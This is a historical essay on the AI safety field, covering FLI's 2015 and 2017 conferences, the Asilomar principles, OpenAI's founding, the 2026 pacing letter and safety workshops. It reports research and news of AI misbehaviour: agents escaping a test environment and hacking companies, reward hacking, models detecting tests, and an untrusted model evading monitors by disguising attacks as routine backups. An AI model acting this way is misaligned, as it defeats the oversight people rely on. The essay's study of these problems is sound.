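Conn writes that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference. By the end of 2015, many more could talk about it without embarrassment, but participants' statements suggest the conference changed what they said in public more than what they believed.

The shift in opinion since 2009 that Selman described in his talk happened before the conference, so the conference could not have caused it. Later statements are favourable but not very revealing. In July, Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, called the grant programme "much needed" because it filled a gap in research funding. Veloso welcomed the chance to make robots more transparent. Rossi, Veloso and Dietterich had all just won grants, and Rossi had also helped to organise the conference. None of the three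 said that anyone in San Juan had changed their mind, and the problems they described did not depend on superintelligence.

Better evidence comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of American computer science, which FLI did not pay. An NSF official contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell then argued for wording similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. Open Philanthropy, which reported this, came to think that academics like Russell had more influence over public funders than it had supposed. It also suspected a connection between FLI's programme and a new Pentagon programme on explainable AI, but had no specific information to support this.

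That summer FLI published a more demanding letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, including LeCun, Norvig and Hassabis. Researchers could support the ban without taking the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously.

Open Philanthropy believed that the grant round had made safety research seem more legitimate but could not say by how much. A young researcher in 2016 could show a sceptical supervisor a list of signatories that included the heads of major laboratories, and could apply for funding that had not existed two years before. Both would have helped even if nobody had changed their mind at the conference. FLI repeated the format at Asilomar in 2017.

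### The founding of OpenAI

According to its own timeline, OpenAI began as a non-profit in November 2015 and announced itself the following month (OpenAI 2024). Two of its founders, Musk and Sutskever, had attended the Puerto Rico conference, but their co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman are not on the participant list.

Sutskever was a research scientist at Google when he attended. *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk played a key role in recruiting him to OpenAI. Their time together in San Juan plausibly made the recruitment easier. Sutskever stayed in touch with FLI after the conference, and in June 2015 he spoke at a dinner it held in San Francisco with Russell, Shanahan and Tallinn. But neither the dinner nor the two men's presence in San Juan shows that anyone planned a new laboratory at the conference.

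OpenAI's founders had reasons to act besides the conference. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a critical blog post, traces Musk's concern to the arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, which he could have read without going to Puerto Rico. Altman, who did not attend, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

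According to Quotewise, a quotation website, Yudkowsky said of a conference on the risk of AI disaster, evidently this one, that "what came out of that conference was OpenAI". He called OpenAI "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". In his view, its founders had mistaken the problem. They feared that a secretive elite would control powerful AI, whereas he feared that nobody knew how to build it safely, in which case giving it to more people would make things worse.

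Musk had said that he wanted AI to be widespread. *Should AI Be Open*, an essay the Future of Life Institute (FLI) carried on its website, compared this to preventing a nuclear monopoly by sending every household instructions for building a bomb. FLI was still spending Musk's $10 million. Musk says he gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He later sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's purpose of safe development by turning it into a for-profit company, and lost in 2026 (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*).

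About six years after OpenAI's launch, Yudkowsky also claimed that it had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" in the field. Commenters in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* tried to work out what he meant. One argued that a second leading laboratory made it harder for developers to agree to slow down when the technology became dangerous, and that OpenAI's publications had attracted more competitors. That commenter conceded that other laboratories would plausibly have appeared anyway. Another doubted that much cooperation would have developed in those six years without OpenAI, and a third asked whether OpenAI had stopped safety researchers from talking to one another.

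Little in the public record suggests that the Puerto Rico participants had a working agreement that OpenAI could have broken. The letter contained no promise to share results, limit competition or slow down. Participants may have reached some private understanding, but under the Chatham House Rule only they would know. There was already competition before OpenAI existed, as the guests included the founders of DeepMind and of Vicarious, both companies trying to build human-level AI. But OpenAI may have ended the hope that a few people who had met and liked one another could keep that competition friendly.

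## The Asilomar conference of 2017 and its 23 principles

In January 2017, about a year after OpenAI launched, FLI invited OpenAI's founders and several of their competitors to a second conference and asked everyone there to agree on how AI developers should behave. The conference, "Beneficial AI 2017", took place at Asilomar, where biologists had set limits on recombinant DNA research in 1975. The winners of Musk's grants reported on their work at a workshop on 4 and 5 January, and the main conference followed, ending on 8 January.

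*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists 157 attendees, about twice as many as in Puerto Rico, though one entry is only a question mark. The list omits Hassabis, who gave a talk. OpenAI founders Musk, Altman and Sutskever attended, as did Legg and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Larry Page of Google and Yann LeCun of Facebook. The sessions on economics, human-level AI, superintelligence and law followed the pattern of 2015, but the policy speakers now included people from Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union.

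FLI posted talks with the speakers' permission and expected to post almost all of them. The arguments over the principles are much harder to reconstruct. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), written by a blogger who attended, explains that the conference's policy discouraged detailed accounts of who said what.

### How FLI arrived at the text

The organisers began with existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). They compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology and merged overlapping items into a draft set of principles. They then surveyed the attendees, who suggested improvements and additions, and the organisers revised the draft heavily before the meeting.

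At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list. They wrote several new principles, improved some of the old ones, and in several cases produced rival versions of the same principle. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

The conference programme had two two-hour breakout sessions, so the groups had only four hours for the whole list if they did all their redrafting then. Gizmodo reported that the discussions were often contentious. FLI's account of the process omits the level of support for each principle and the wording of the versions that failed. Either would have shown where the participants disagreed.

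FLI then invited the public to sign. CSER (2017) reported more than 1,500 signatures by the end of January, and Gizmodo later counted nearly 2,300, including 880 from AI and robotics researchers. The total on FLI's website has since reached 5,720. *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, an encyclopedia article, divides the signatories into 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others. About twice as many people signed the 2015 open letter, perhaps because it was easier to agree with one general letter than with 23 principles.

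### The principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) arranges them in three groups.

| Group | Principles | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Research issues | 1 to 5 | The goal and funding of research, exchange with policymakers, openness among researchers, race avoidance |
| Ethics and values | 6 to 18 | Safety, explanations of failures and court decisions, responsibility, value alignment, privacy, shared benefits, human control, autonomous weapons |
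| Longer-term issues | 19 to 23 | Limits on AI's capabilities, planning for advanced AI, catastrophic and existential risks, recursive self-improvement, superintelligence |

The last group of principles shows how far the public conversation had moved since 2015. FLI's letter that year avoided any mention of superintelligence or human extinction. Two years later, at least nine in ten participants supported principles that named both superintelligence and existential risk. FLI had chosen the participants, so they were not a representative sample of the profession, but many of them ran major research groups and had reputations to protect.

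Principle 5, on race avoidance, is weaker than its title suggests. It commits teams to "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Two laboratories could race each other and still comply, as long as neither neglected safety. The wording also presupposes that safety standards exist, and Gizmodo pointed out that the industry had no formal ones. The principle does not specify what cooperation would involve or who would check it. The philosopher Susan Schneider had a similar worry about principle 4, which calls for a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency. She told Conn (2017), in *Susan Schneider Interview*, that some organisations, including governments, might not follow it.

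Under Principle 10, on value alignment, designers of highly autonomous systems should build them so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". Good test results would not meet this standard, since a system might behave well for a year and then change when its circumstances did. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, defended the principle by citing the lesson of Bostrom's paperclip story, that a machine will optimise whatever people tell it to. Francesca Rossi wanted to extend the principle to systems that only advise a human decision-maker.

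The principle leaves open which human values designers should use. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, told Gizmodo that people at Asilomar talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but little about what those values are. He thought a system perfectly aligned with the wrong values could be a terrible weapon. Participants could therefore agree that AI should be aligned while disagreeing about what a well-aligned system would do.

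Principle 22 covers recursive self-improvement, which I. J. Good had described in the 1960s. Systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or numbers must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". Most of the other principles use "should", so "must" is unusually firm. But the principle does not forbid such systems or define "strict". Because it covers only systems "designed" to do this, it may not apply when a company uses a general-purpose model to write code for its successor. That case was hypothetical in 2017, but AI companies were facing it by 2026.

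### What a 90% threshold does to wording

If all 157 people on the list answered the final survey, 16 objectors would have been enough to block any principle. Either side of the previous decade's main dispute, over whether superhuman AI was a serious prospect, could easily have produced that many. Sceptics would have objected to a principle that called superhuman AI likely, and the people from MIRI and FHI would have objected to one that called it remote. With rival versions on the ballot, the version both sides could accept was the most likely to pass.

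Principle 19, on capability caution, states that, since there is no consensus, people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and said that as a scientist he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything, "so of course I agree". But the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He thought this distracted people from more pressing problems, such as job losses or a terrorist using AI to kill. In the fuller version of his comment, the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he added that a number of people at the meeting held the view he objected to.

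Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, interpreted the same principle as a reason to expect the worst. He argued that safety researchers should assume AI will become maximally capable, just as cryptographers design for the most capable attacker they can imagine. Weld would have rejected that as a plan for spending money or attention. They could both sign because the principle rules out confident claims that AI will stop at some level, which neither wanted to make, and doesn't address how soon or how likely AI is to reach any level. Gizmodo's reporter went further than either, taking it to mean that people should "never, ever" underestimate artificial superintelligence.

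So 90% support for a sentence does not imply 90% support for any particular policy. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, defended the broad call for "beneficial intelligence" in principle 1, saying he hoped people would interpret it in many ways because the point was to make developers think about consequences at all. Some principles that met the threshold were more specific. Principle 8 would require any AI system involved in a court's decision to give an explanation that a competent human authority could audit, and a judge could tell whether a given product did so.

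### California's endorsement

In April 2018, Kevin Kiley, a member of the California Assembly, introduced a resolution supporting the principles. It attracted 73 sponsors and passed the Assembly in June and the Senate on 30 August, according to *ACR 215* (2018), a record on the legislative tracking site Plural Policy. The resolution, published as the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), reprints all 23 and expresses support for them as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. Its only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send out copies.

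The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the endorsement a "historic" show of support but acknowledged that the principles did not establish enforceable policies. Kiley said the endorsement would help reinforce California's competitive edge in AI. This is an odd benefit to claim, since the principles include race avoidance.

An almost identical resolution came before the Assembly in 2023. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), described the principles as putting people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, although none of them mentions profits. This made them a restraint on the industry, whereas politicians five years earlier had seen them as a boost to it. The analysis also remarked that the measure did not specifically address the threat of extinction,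 although principle 21 refers to existential risks.

No company or campaign group registered support for or opposition to the 2023 resolution with the committee. Firms lobby hard against bills that could cost them money, so their silence suggests they did not expect this one to do so. The Assembly passed it 74 to 0, and the last action listed in Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) is its referral to a Senate committee. The analysis also lists two bills from the same year that would have had practical effects, one to create a state Office of Artificial Intelligence and one to regulate automated decision tools. Both had stalled in the appropriations committees.

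### Later principles, and a third conference

The Future of Life Institute says the Asilomar principles are widely recognized as "formative to many subsequent AI ethics and governance efforts". Governments, companies and international bodies issued many sets of AI principles in the following years, and much of their content overlaps with FLI's. But FLI had started from earlier reports. Gizmodo mentions earlier attempts at guidelines by the White House, by an engineering standards body and by the committee of Horvitz's One Hundred Year Study at Stanford. Anyone drafting principles on safety, privacy or transparency in 2019 could have found the ideas in this earlier work without reading the Asilomar list.

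Copied wording is stronger evidence of the principles' influence. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration from Stop the Race to Replace Humans that campaigners were circulating in 2026, repeats the first clause of principle 16 word for word: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Principle 22 calls for strict controls on AI systems that improve or copy themselves. The campaigners went further, stating that developers must not build systems that can do so autonomously.

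The phrase may not have spread far beyond FLI and its allies, however. The declaration's demand for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in closely follows a statement that FLI published in September 2025, so the drafters were evidently working from FLI's texts in general. The principles gave FLI and its allies language they could reuse, but this is not evidence that governments or companies adopted it.

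FLI's third conference, Beneficial AGI 2019, began in Puerto Rico on 2 January 2019. Its title referred to AGI, whereas the titles of the two earlier conferences had referred to AI, so the subject that Weld considered a distraction had become the main one. The conference does not seem to have produced an agreed text like the 2015 letter or the 2017 principles, so outsiders have little to trace.

### Race avoidance and the race

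By 2018, research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed the principles. They signed as individuals, so their signatures did not bind their companies. When Gizmodo asked Aguirre why competitors would share their research, he pointed to the Partnership on AI, a new industry group that might make cooperation more valuable to companies than secrecy.

Six years after Asilomar, FLI evidently thought voluntary cooperation had not been enough. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking all laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model.

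On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that these companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

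The timing helped them. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

The copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories on the first day, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 by early August. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi quotes a rough estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

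At least five signatories had been at Asilomar in 2017: Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Anca Dragan, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Amodei had attended as an OpenAI researcher. By 2026 he was running Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and Sutskever had left OpenAI for another rival. Both had heard the case for cooperation at Asilomar, and they were now asking a government to help make cooperation possible.

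The organisers of the letter faced the same drafting problem as FLI. Zvi admired their choice of "pacing" over "pause", and their decision not to spell out the danger of extinction, because people with very different views could then sign. Nate Soares of MIRI thought they were "softpedaling". He argued that "emerging risks" would make readers think of AI models that break into other companies, while many signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned response would be better than a panicked one. His position resembles Weld's in 2017. But the 2026 signatories did at least ask a specific government for something it could visibly do or fail to do.

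The letter does not prove that any company broke principle 5, since a company can move fast without lowering its safety standards. The Business Times' opinion article *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* accuses companies more directly. It alleges that nine of the twelve leading AI companies had set thresholds for when a model called for extra caution, then moved them as competition grew. If true, this is close to what the principle was meant to prevent. A related article, The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), makes the milder point that the companies' thresholds had no common benchmark. Without one, it is hard to say what counts as cutting corners.

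The companies also fell short of principle 10, which says, roughly, that highly autonomous systems should come with assurance that they will keep behaving well. Zvi quotes a Google DeepMind employee who signed the letter and works on alignment: "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

### Vocabulary and enforcement

Defenders of early principles can reasonably say that nobody in 2017 could have written good rules for systems that did not exist, but that a conference could settle on terms and aims for later lawmakers to use. The legislator who wrote California's 2023 resolution argued along these lines that the principles, though not binding, were a useful framework. Lin added that norms can work without legal penalties. He told Gizmodo that the United States had not joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but complied "so far" because breaking such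 a strong norm would have serious consequences.

The landmine comparison also suggests why the Asilomar norm was weak. Other governments can find out when an army lays mines, and the treaty defines the weapons it covers. But a laboratory can shorten its safety tests in private to release a model before a rival, and the principles do not specify how long those tests should be. Critics such as Gizmodo's reporter warned at the time that developers could violate the principles and "face no consequences", and that a company with soaring profits might not care about condemnation.

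The evidence favours the critics on whether the principles changed conduct. The employees who were best placed to know of an effective agreement between the laboratories wrote in 2026 that the tools for one did not exist. Nobody has traced a delayed release or a shared safety test to principle 5, though the principles may have made individual researchers more careful in ways that left no record, and competition might have been worse without them. The defenders have a better case that the principles influenced the wording of later documents, although even there the clearest borrowings are California's two resolutions, which reprinted the list, and a declaration close to FLI's own campaigns.

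In September 2026, state lawmakers who wanted more than general support appealed directly to the laboratories. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), by the lead sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, called on the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. The statement did not mention the Asilomar principles, but it called for the verification that principle 5 had lacked.

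That month Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, he explained that Anthropic had tried to get companies to compete on safety, in a "race to the top", but that he now thought the risks called for more prudence. Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who had all been at Asilomar, publicly agreed with him. Later in the year, Zvi's *AI #197* reported that OpenAI was allowing some form of embedded outside evaluators and had proposed a way to measure the pace of progress. The competition continued, and Zvi's *AI #195* had just covered new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a single week's post.

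Aguirre saw a virtue in 2017 in principles that people could interpret in many ways, but wanted something firmer by 2026. In *Statement*, a response to world leaders' speeches at the United Nations, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but insisted that the urgency of the situation required "practical solutions".

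## Safety workshops at machine learning conferences, 2014 to 2026

FLI chose who attended the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences, and most machine learning researchers were never invited. Thousands of them go each year to NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, NIPS until 2018), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) or the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). A paper in the main programme at any of these counts heavily towards a job or promotion. The conferences also host workshops, which gave people worried about AI safety a way to reach these researchers.

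Researchers worried about discrimination held workshops at machine learning conferences before safety researchers did. The description of a 2014 NeurIPS workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, cites a report to the American president warning that data-driven decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it. The organisers presented this as a technical challenge for people who build learning systems. Safety researchers soon began to present their own concerns in a similar way.

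### How a workshop gets onto the programme

Prospective organisers compete for workshop slots. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) asked for three pages about the topic and two about the organisers, and allowed at most eight organisers. Each proposal had to explain why the field needed the workshop now and how it would differ from the hundreds that NeurIPS had hosted before. At least two reviewers assessed each proposal, and the workshop chairs made the final choice by discussion instead of adding up scores.

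Successful organisers get seven to nine hours to fill with invited talks, panels, short talks and posters. They issue their own call for papers and recruit their own reviewers, ideally three for each paper. Accepted papers are "non-archival", meaning NeurIPS leaves them out of its published proceedings. Authors can therefore usually present a half-finished idea at a workshop, collect objections, and later submit a better version to a main conference.

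Workshops are an easy way for a young subject to gain standing. Half a dozen people with a good proposal can put a theme on the programme of a leading conference without getting a paper accepted to the main programme.

Acceptance at a NeurIPS workshop is weaker evidence that a paper is right than an outsider might think. The NeurIPS chairs approve a workshop before anyone has submitted a paper to it, based on whether the topic is timely and the organisers are competent. The organisers then pick the reviewers who judge the papers, and in a small field those reviewers may well be the authors' friends.

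Workshop slots at NeurIPS have become much harder to get. The conference accepted 63 of 106 proposals (59%) in 2022 (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*, 2022) and 102 of 454 valid proposals (22%) in 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026). The chairs also balance research areas and may take only one or two proposals on overlapping topics, so the number of safety workshops in a given year is a poor measure of demand for them.

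### From societal impact to alignment, 2015 to 2017

A few people organised most of the early safety sessions. Jacob Steinhardt, who attended the Puerto Rico conference, helped run four of the six listed here.

| Session | Conference | Organisers | Subject or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms Among Us | NIPS, December 2015 | Michael Osborne, Adrian Weller, Murray Shanahan | Privacy, military robotics, employment, liability |
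| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | ICML, June 2016 | Jacob Steinhardt, Thomas Dietterich, Percy Liang, Andrew Critch, Jessica Taylor, Adrian Weller | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring |
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | NIPS, December 2016 | Jacob Steinhardt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Adrian Weller, David Duvenaud, Percy Liang | 29 papers |
| Aligned Artificial Intelligence | NIPS, December 2017 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jacob Steinhardt, David Duvenaud, David Krueger, Anca Dragan | Systems that pursue the objective their users intended |
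| Safe ML | ICLR, 2019 | Victoria Krakovna and others | 35 papers, about 100 people |
| ML Safety Workshop | NeurIPS, December 2022 | Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt, Nicholas Carlini | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety |

The 2015 session was a symposium, a longer event for topics of wide interest. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence writes in his blog post *Machine Learning Futures* (2016) that the NIPS committee had revived the format because it feared that big subjects such as deep learning would otherwise dominate the conference. It chose three proposals, including this one. The symposium's organisers wanted researchers to join the public debate about their work rather than become its victims, as they thought had happened in genetic engineering (Imperial College London's *Algorithms Among Us* (2015)). Conn's *NIPS Symposium 2015*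 (2015) reports that Shanahan had been in San Juan that January and that FLI co-sponsored the symposium. Lawrence writes that it covered long-term fears as well as short-term effects, and that the audience received it warmly.

The next session was more technical. Steinhardt, who had support from FLI's 2015 grants, wanted papers on how to be confident that a system that had performed well would continue to do so when its inputs changed. The call for papers, *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), gave self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples. Two of the six organisers, Critch and Taylor, came from MIRI, but the call did not mention superintelligence. One of its questions was how an autonomous agent should act "when confronting radically new contexts", which could describe a car in its first snowstorm or a machine that had just become much more capable than its designers. Dietterich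 already had an FLI grant to study such situations, so his ordinary research interests and MIRI's fears led to overlapping questions.

CSER co-sponsored the workshop's December edition and wrote in *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* that regular workshops of this kind "embed safety in the wider field" and give authors somewhere to publish. The Future of Life Institute noted that two other sessions that year, on law and on interpretable models, dealt with near-term safety, while this workshop also covered long-term problems.

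By 2017 the organisers were willing to put alignment in the title. The description of NeurIPS's *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* workshop compares AI systems with employees whose incentives do not match their employer's interests. It adds that systems that learn by trial and error quite often "hack" their reward by collecting a high score in a way their designers never wanted. Jan Leike spoke about learning reward functions, and Owain Evans about learning from people's considered judgements. The Future of Life Institute's report on the conference, *Deep Safety* (2017), gave its author's general sense that near-term safety was now mainstream and long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream".

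### What researchers submitted

In 2019, ICLR offered workshops on particular topics for the first time. One of the main aims of its Safe ML workshop was to bring near-term and long-term safety researchers together. Krakovna (2019), a co-organiser, counted the accepted papers by topic in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*. Only 5 of the 35 concerned long-term safety or alignment, which suggests that the aim was a little optimistic about the long-term side. Another 14 dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give the wrong answer. Five were on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and the remaining 11 covered subjects from fairness to privacy.

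Some of those five long-term papers made abstract worries testable. Krueger and colleagues considered a household robot whose task is to predict whether its owner will want coffee. The robot can improve its score by waking her early, which makes her easier to predict. They showed experimentally that certain training methods give a system an incentive to change its task in this way, and they showed how to remove the incentive.

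Ryan Carey's paper tested "quantilizers", the subject of a paper at an earlier workshop, AAAI's 2016 *AI, Ethics, and Society*. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action tends to find any flaw in how its designers measure success. A quantilizer instead picks at random from, say, the best 5% of the actions a person might ordinarily take, so it does fairly well and seldom hits on a disastrous loophole. Carey adapted simple simulated tasks and a video game so that the score an agent saw differed from what the designer wanted. The quantilizer avoided gaming the score and did better by the true measure than either an ordinary learning agent or one that imitated people. From 2019, AAAI's conference also hosted the SafeAI workshop series, which put more emphasis on engineering dependable systems.

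To draw more attention to long-term risks, the organisers of the 2022 workshop at NeurIPS offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk and engaged with existing arguments about it. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), their announcement on a forum for effective altruists, described the workshop as, to their knowledge, the first at a top machine learning conference to emphasise such risks explicitly. Seven years after FLI's open letter, organisers still used milder language for the conference's own audience. NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* referred to "long-term and long-tail safety risks" and did not mention extinction.

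The workshop took place online, and its posters covered a wide range of topics. One team reverse-engineered the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and found that it blocked sexual images but not violence or gore. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate continued work that Evans had proposed in 2015 by asking how wrong a machine's model of human behaviour can be before the machine draws the wrong conclusions about what people want. Another poster was about teaching image classifiers to recognise categories from few training examples, which is a real problem but far removed from losing control of AI.

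### Did the workshops lead or follow?

The obvious rival explanation for the field's growth is a paper. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané, came out on 21 June 2016. It described five ways in which a system might cause an accident and illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

- it might knock over a vase because its goal rewards only speed (a negative side effect);
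- it might stop itself from seeing messes instead of removing them (reward hacking);
- it might have to judge which stray objects are rubbish when it cannot keep asking its owner (scalable oversight);
- it might try a wet mop on an electrical socket to see what happens (unsafe exploration);
- it might apply what it learned in an office to a factory floor (distributional shift).

Steinhardt's first workshop took place two days after the paper appeared, but its call for papers had gone out in April, so neither could have led to the other. Steinhardt helped write the paper and run the workshop. Four of the paper's six authors were also the technical advisers who reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy that year. The paper and the workshops seem to have come from one small network of people who wanted to present safety as ordinary machine learning.

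"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" seems to have done more than the workshops to set the field's vocabulary. Side effects, reward hacking and safe exploration all reappear as headings in Krakovna's 2019 workshop, and a 2022 poster was about side effects. Researchers could cite the paper without attending a workshop. The workshops were useful as a place for its readers to meet, which suggests they played a supporting role.

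Long-term work could also reach the main programme without passing through a workshop. In December 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues presented a paper at the main NIPS conference on a machine that learns a person's reward function from her instructive demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell also co-organised a workshop at that conference. The 2022 poster on side effects uses a framework descended from this kind of work, so in that case an idea went from the main conference to a workshop.

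Robustness research followed a similar path. Half of the near-term submissions to the 2019 workshop were about adversarial examples because the subject was already popular, so it took up much of the workshop. Ian Goodfellow, one of the field's best-known researchers, urged his colleagues there to look beyond tiny changes to a single image, and a panel recommended studying more realistic threats. The 2022 study of Stable Diffusion's filter was closer to what they had asked for. By 2023 the most dramatic attacks were "jailbreaks", prompts that get a language model to do what its developers have trained it to refuse. The panel probably had little to do with this change, because by then companies had released language models that anyone could try to break.

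Little evidence also connects the workshops with the hiring of safety researchers by the leading companies. By 2017 Amodei had moved from Google to OpenAI, and DeepMind employed Leike. Recruiters could have found people at poster sessions, but nobody seems to have recorded how often that happened. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a page by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, says that the field barely existed before 2017 and that its research now appears regularly at major conferences. The charity cites this change as evidence that fieldbuilding works, but it could equally be evidence that AI systems became powerful enough for many researchers to want to study their failures.

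Interpretability has come closest to becoming a separate subject with its own sessions. In 2016, ICML held a workshop on human-interpretable models on the same day as Steinhardt's workshop. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms a neural network has learned, had its own workshop at ICML in 2024 and another at NeurIPS in 2025. The NeurIPS workshop list for December 2026 includes "Interpretability as a Science" in Sydney and "Interpretability for Discovery" in Atlanta.

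Only two of the 102 workshops on that list have "safety" in their titles, and one of the two is about child safety. More than 20 mention AI agents. But workshops such as "Who Verifies the Agents?", "Can We Trust the Judge?" and "Foundations of Language Model Security" cover problems that would have needed a safety workshop ten years earlier. If the aim was to embed safety in the wider field, as CSER put it, the shortage of workshops labelled "safety" may be partly a sign of success. The lack of a label also makes it harder to distinguish people worried about catastrophe from people who want a more reliable product.

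### The Alignment Workshops

Since 2023, safety researchers have also met at workshops organised separately from the large conferences. FAR.AI, a research non-profit founded in 2022, hosts the Alignment Workshops, which have their own venues and guest lists. Several take place just before a large conference, so researchers attending the conference can arrive a day or two early for the workshop.

| Date | Place | Neighbouring conference, if FAR.AI names one | Attendance |
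|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | San Francisco | None | 80 |
| December 2023 | New Orleans | NeurIPS | 149 |
| July 2024 | Vienna | ICML | No figure found |
| October 2024 | Santa Cruz | None | 160 |
| April 2025 | Singapore | ICLR | Over 150 |
| December 2025 | San Diego | NeurIPS | Over 300 |
| March 2026 | London | None | More than 200 |
| July 2026 | Seoul | None | No figure found |

Richard Ngo opened the New Orleans workshop by saying that it should connect different approaches to the risks and focus on concrete research directions, according to *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024). The evening party drew more than 500 people, over three times as many as the workshop, so the organisers could reach more people without admitting them to the talks. People who want to attend the workshops submit an expression of interest. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, kyungeunlim (2026), a newcomer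 who got into the London meeting, found the bar higher than expected.

*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) describes a programme about AI systems that might deceive or sabotage their users, a concern that speakers could discuss directly instead of framing it in terms of self-driving cars. Marius Hobbhahn, who had presented two posters at the 2022 NeurIPS workshop, reported on models that detect when they are being tested. The detection rate was 1–2% in one model from early 2025, but reached 20.6% in experimental models. This undermines safety tests, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently at other times. Asa Cooper Stickland of the UK AI Security Institute tested ways of monitoring a model that developers do not trust. When the monitors could raise false alarms on no more than 1% of harmless actions, the untrusted model still succeeded in 6%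 of its attacks, in part by describing them as routine work such as making backups.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told an audience of 300 specialists why his interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team now works on smaller tasks with a measurable connection to safety. A leading group's change of direction can influence other researchers' plans. Nanda's own team had made the change before the workshop, so he was only announcing it there.

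FAR.AI's claims for the series are harder to accept. In its report on New Orleans, FAR.AI called the workshop "a catalyst that brought AI alignment into the mainstream". ChatGPT had already been out for a year, and a meeting of 149 people, many of them already working on alignment at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, could hardly have had a comparable effect. The report mentions positive feedback but gives no survey results. *Events*, FAR.AI's page about its meetings, quotes praise from Anca Dragan and Yoshua Bengio, who have both been featured speakers. To find out whether the workshops changed anyone's work, FAR.AI would need to ask attendees some months later what they had done differently, and preferably ask rejected applicants too.

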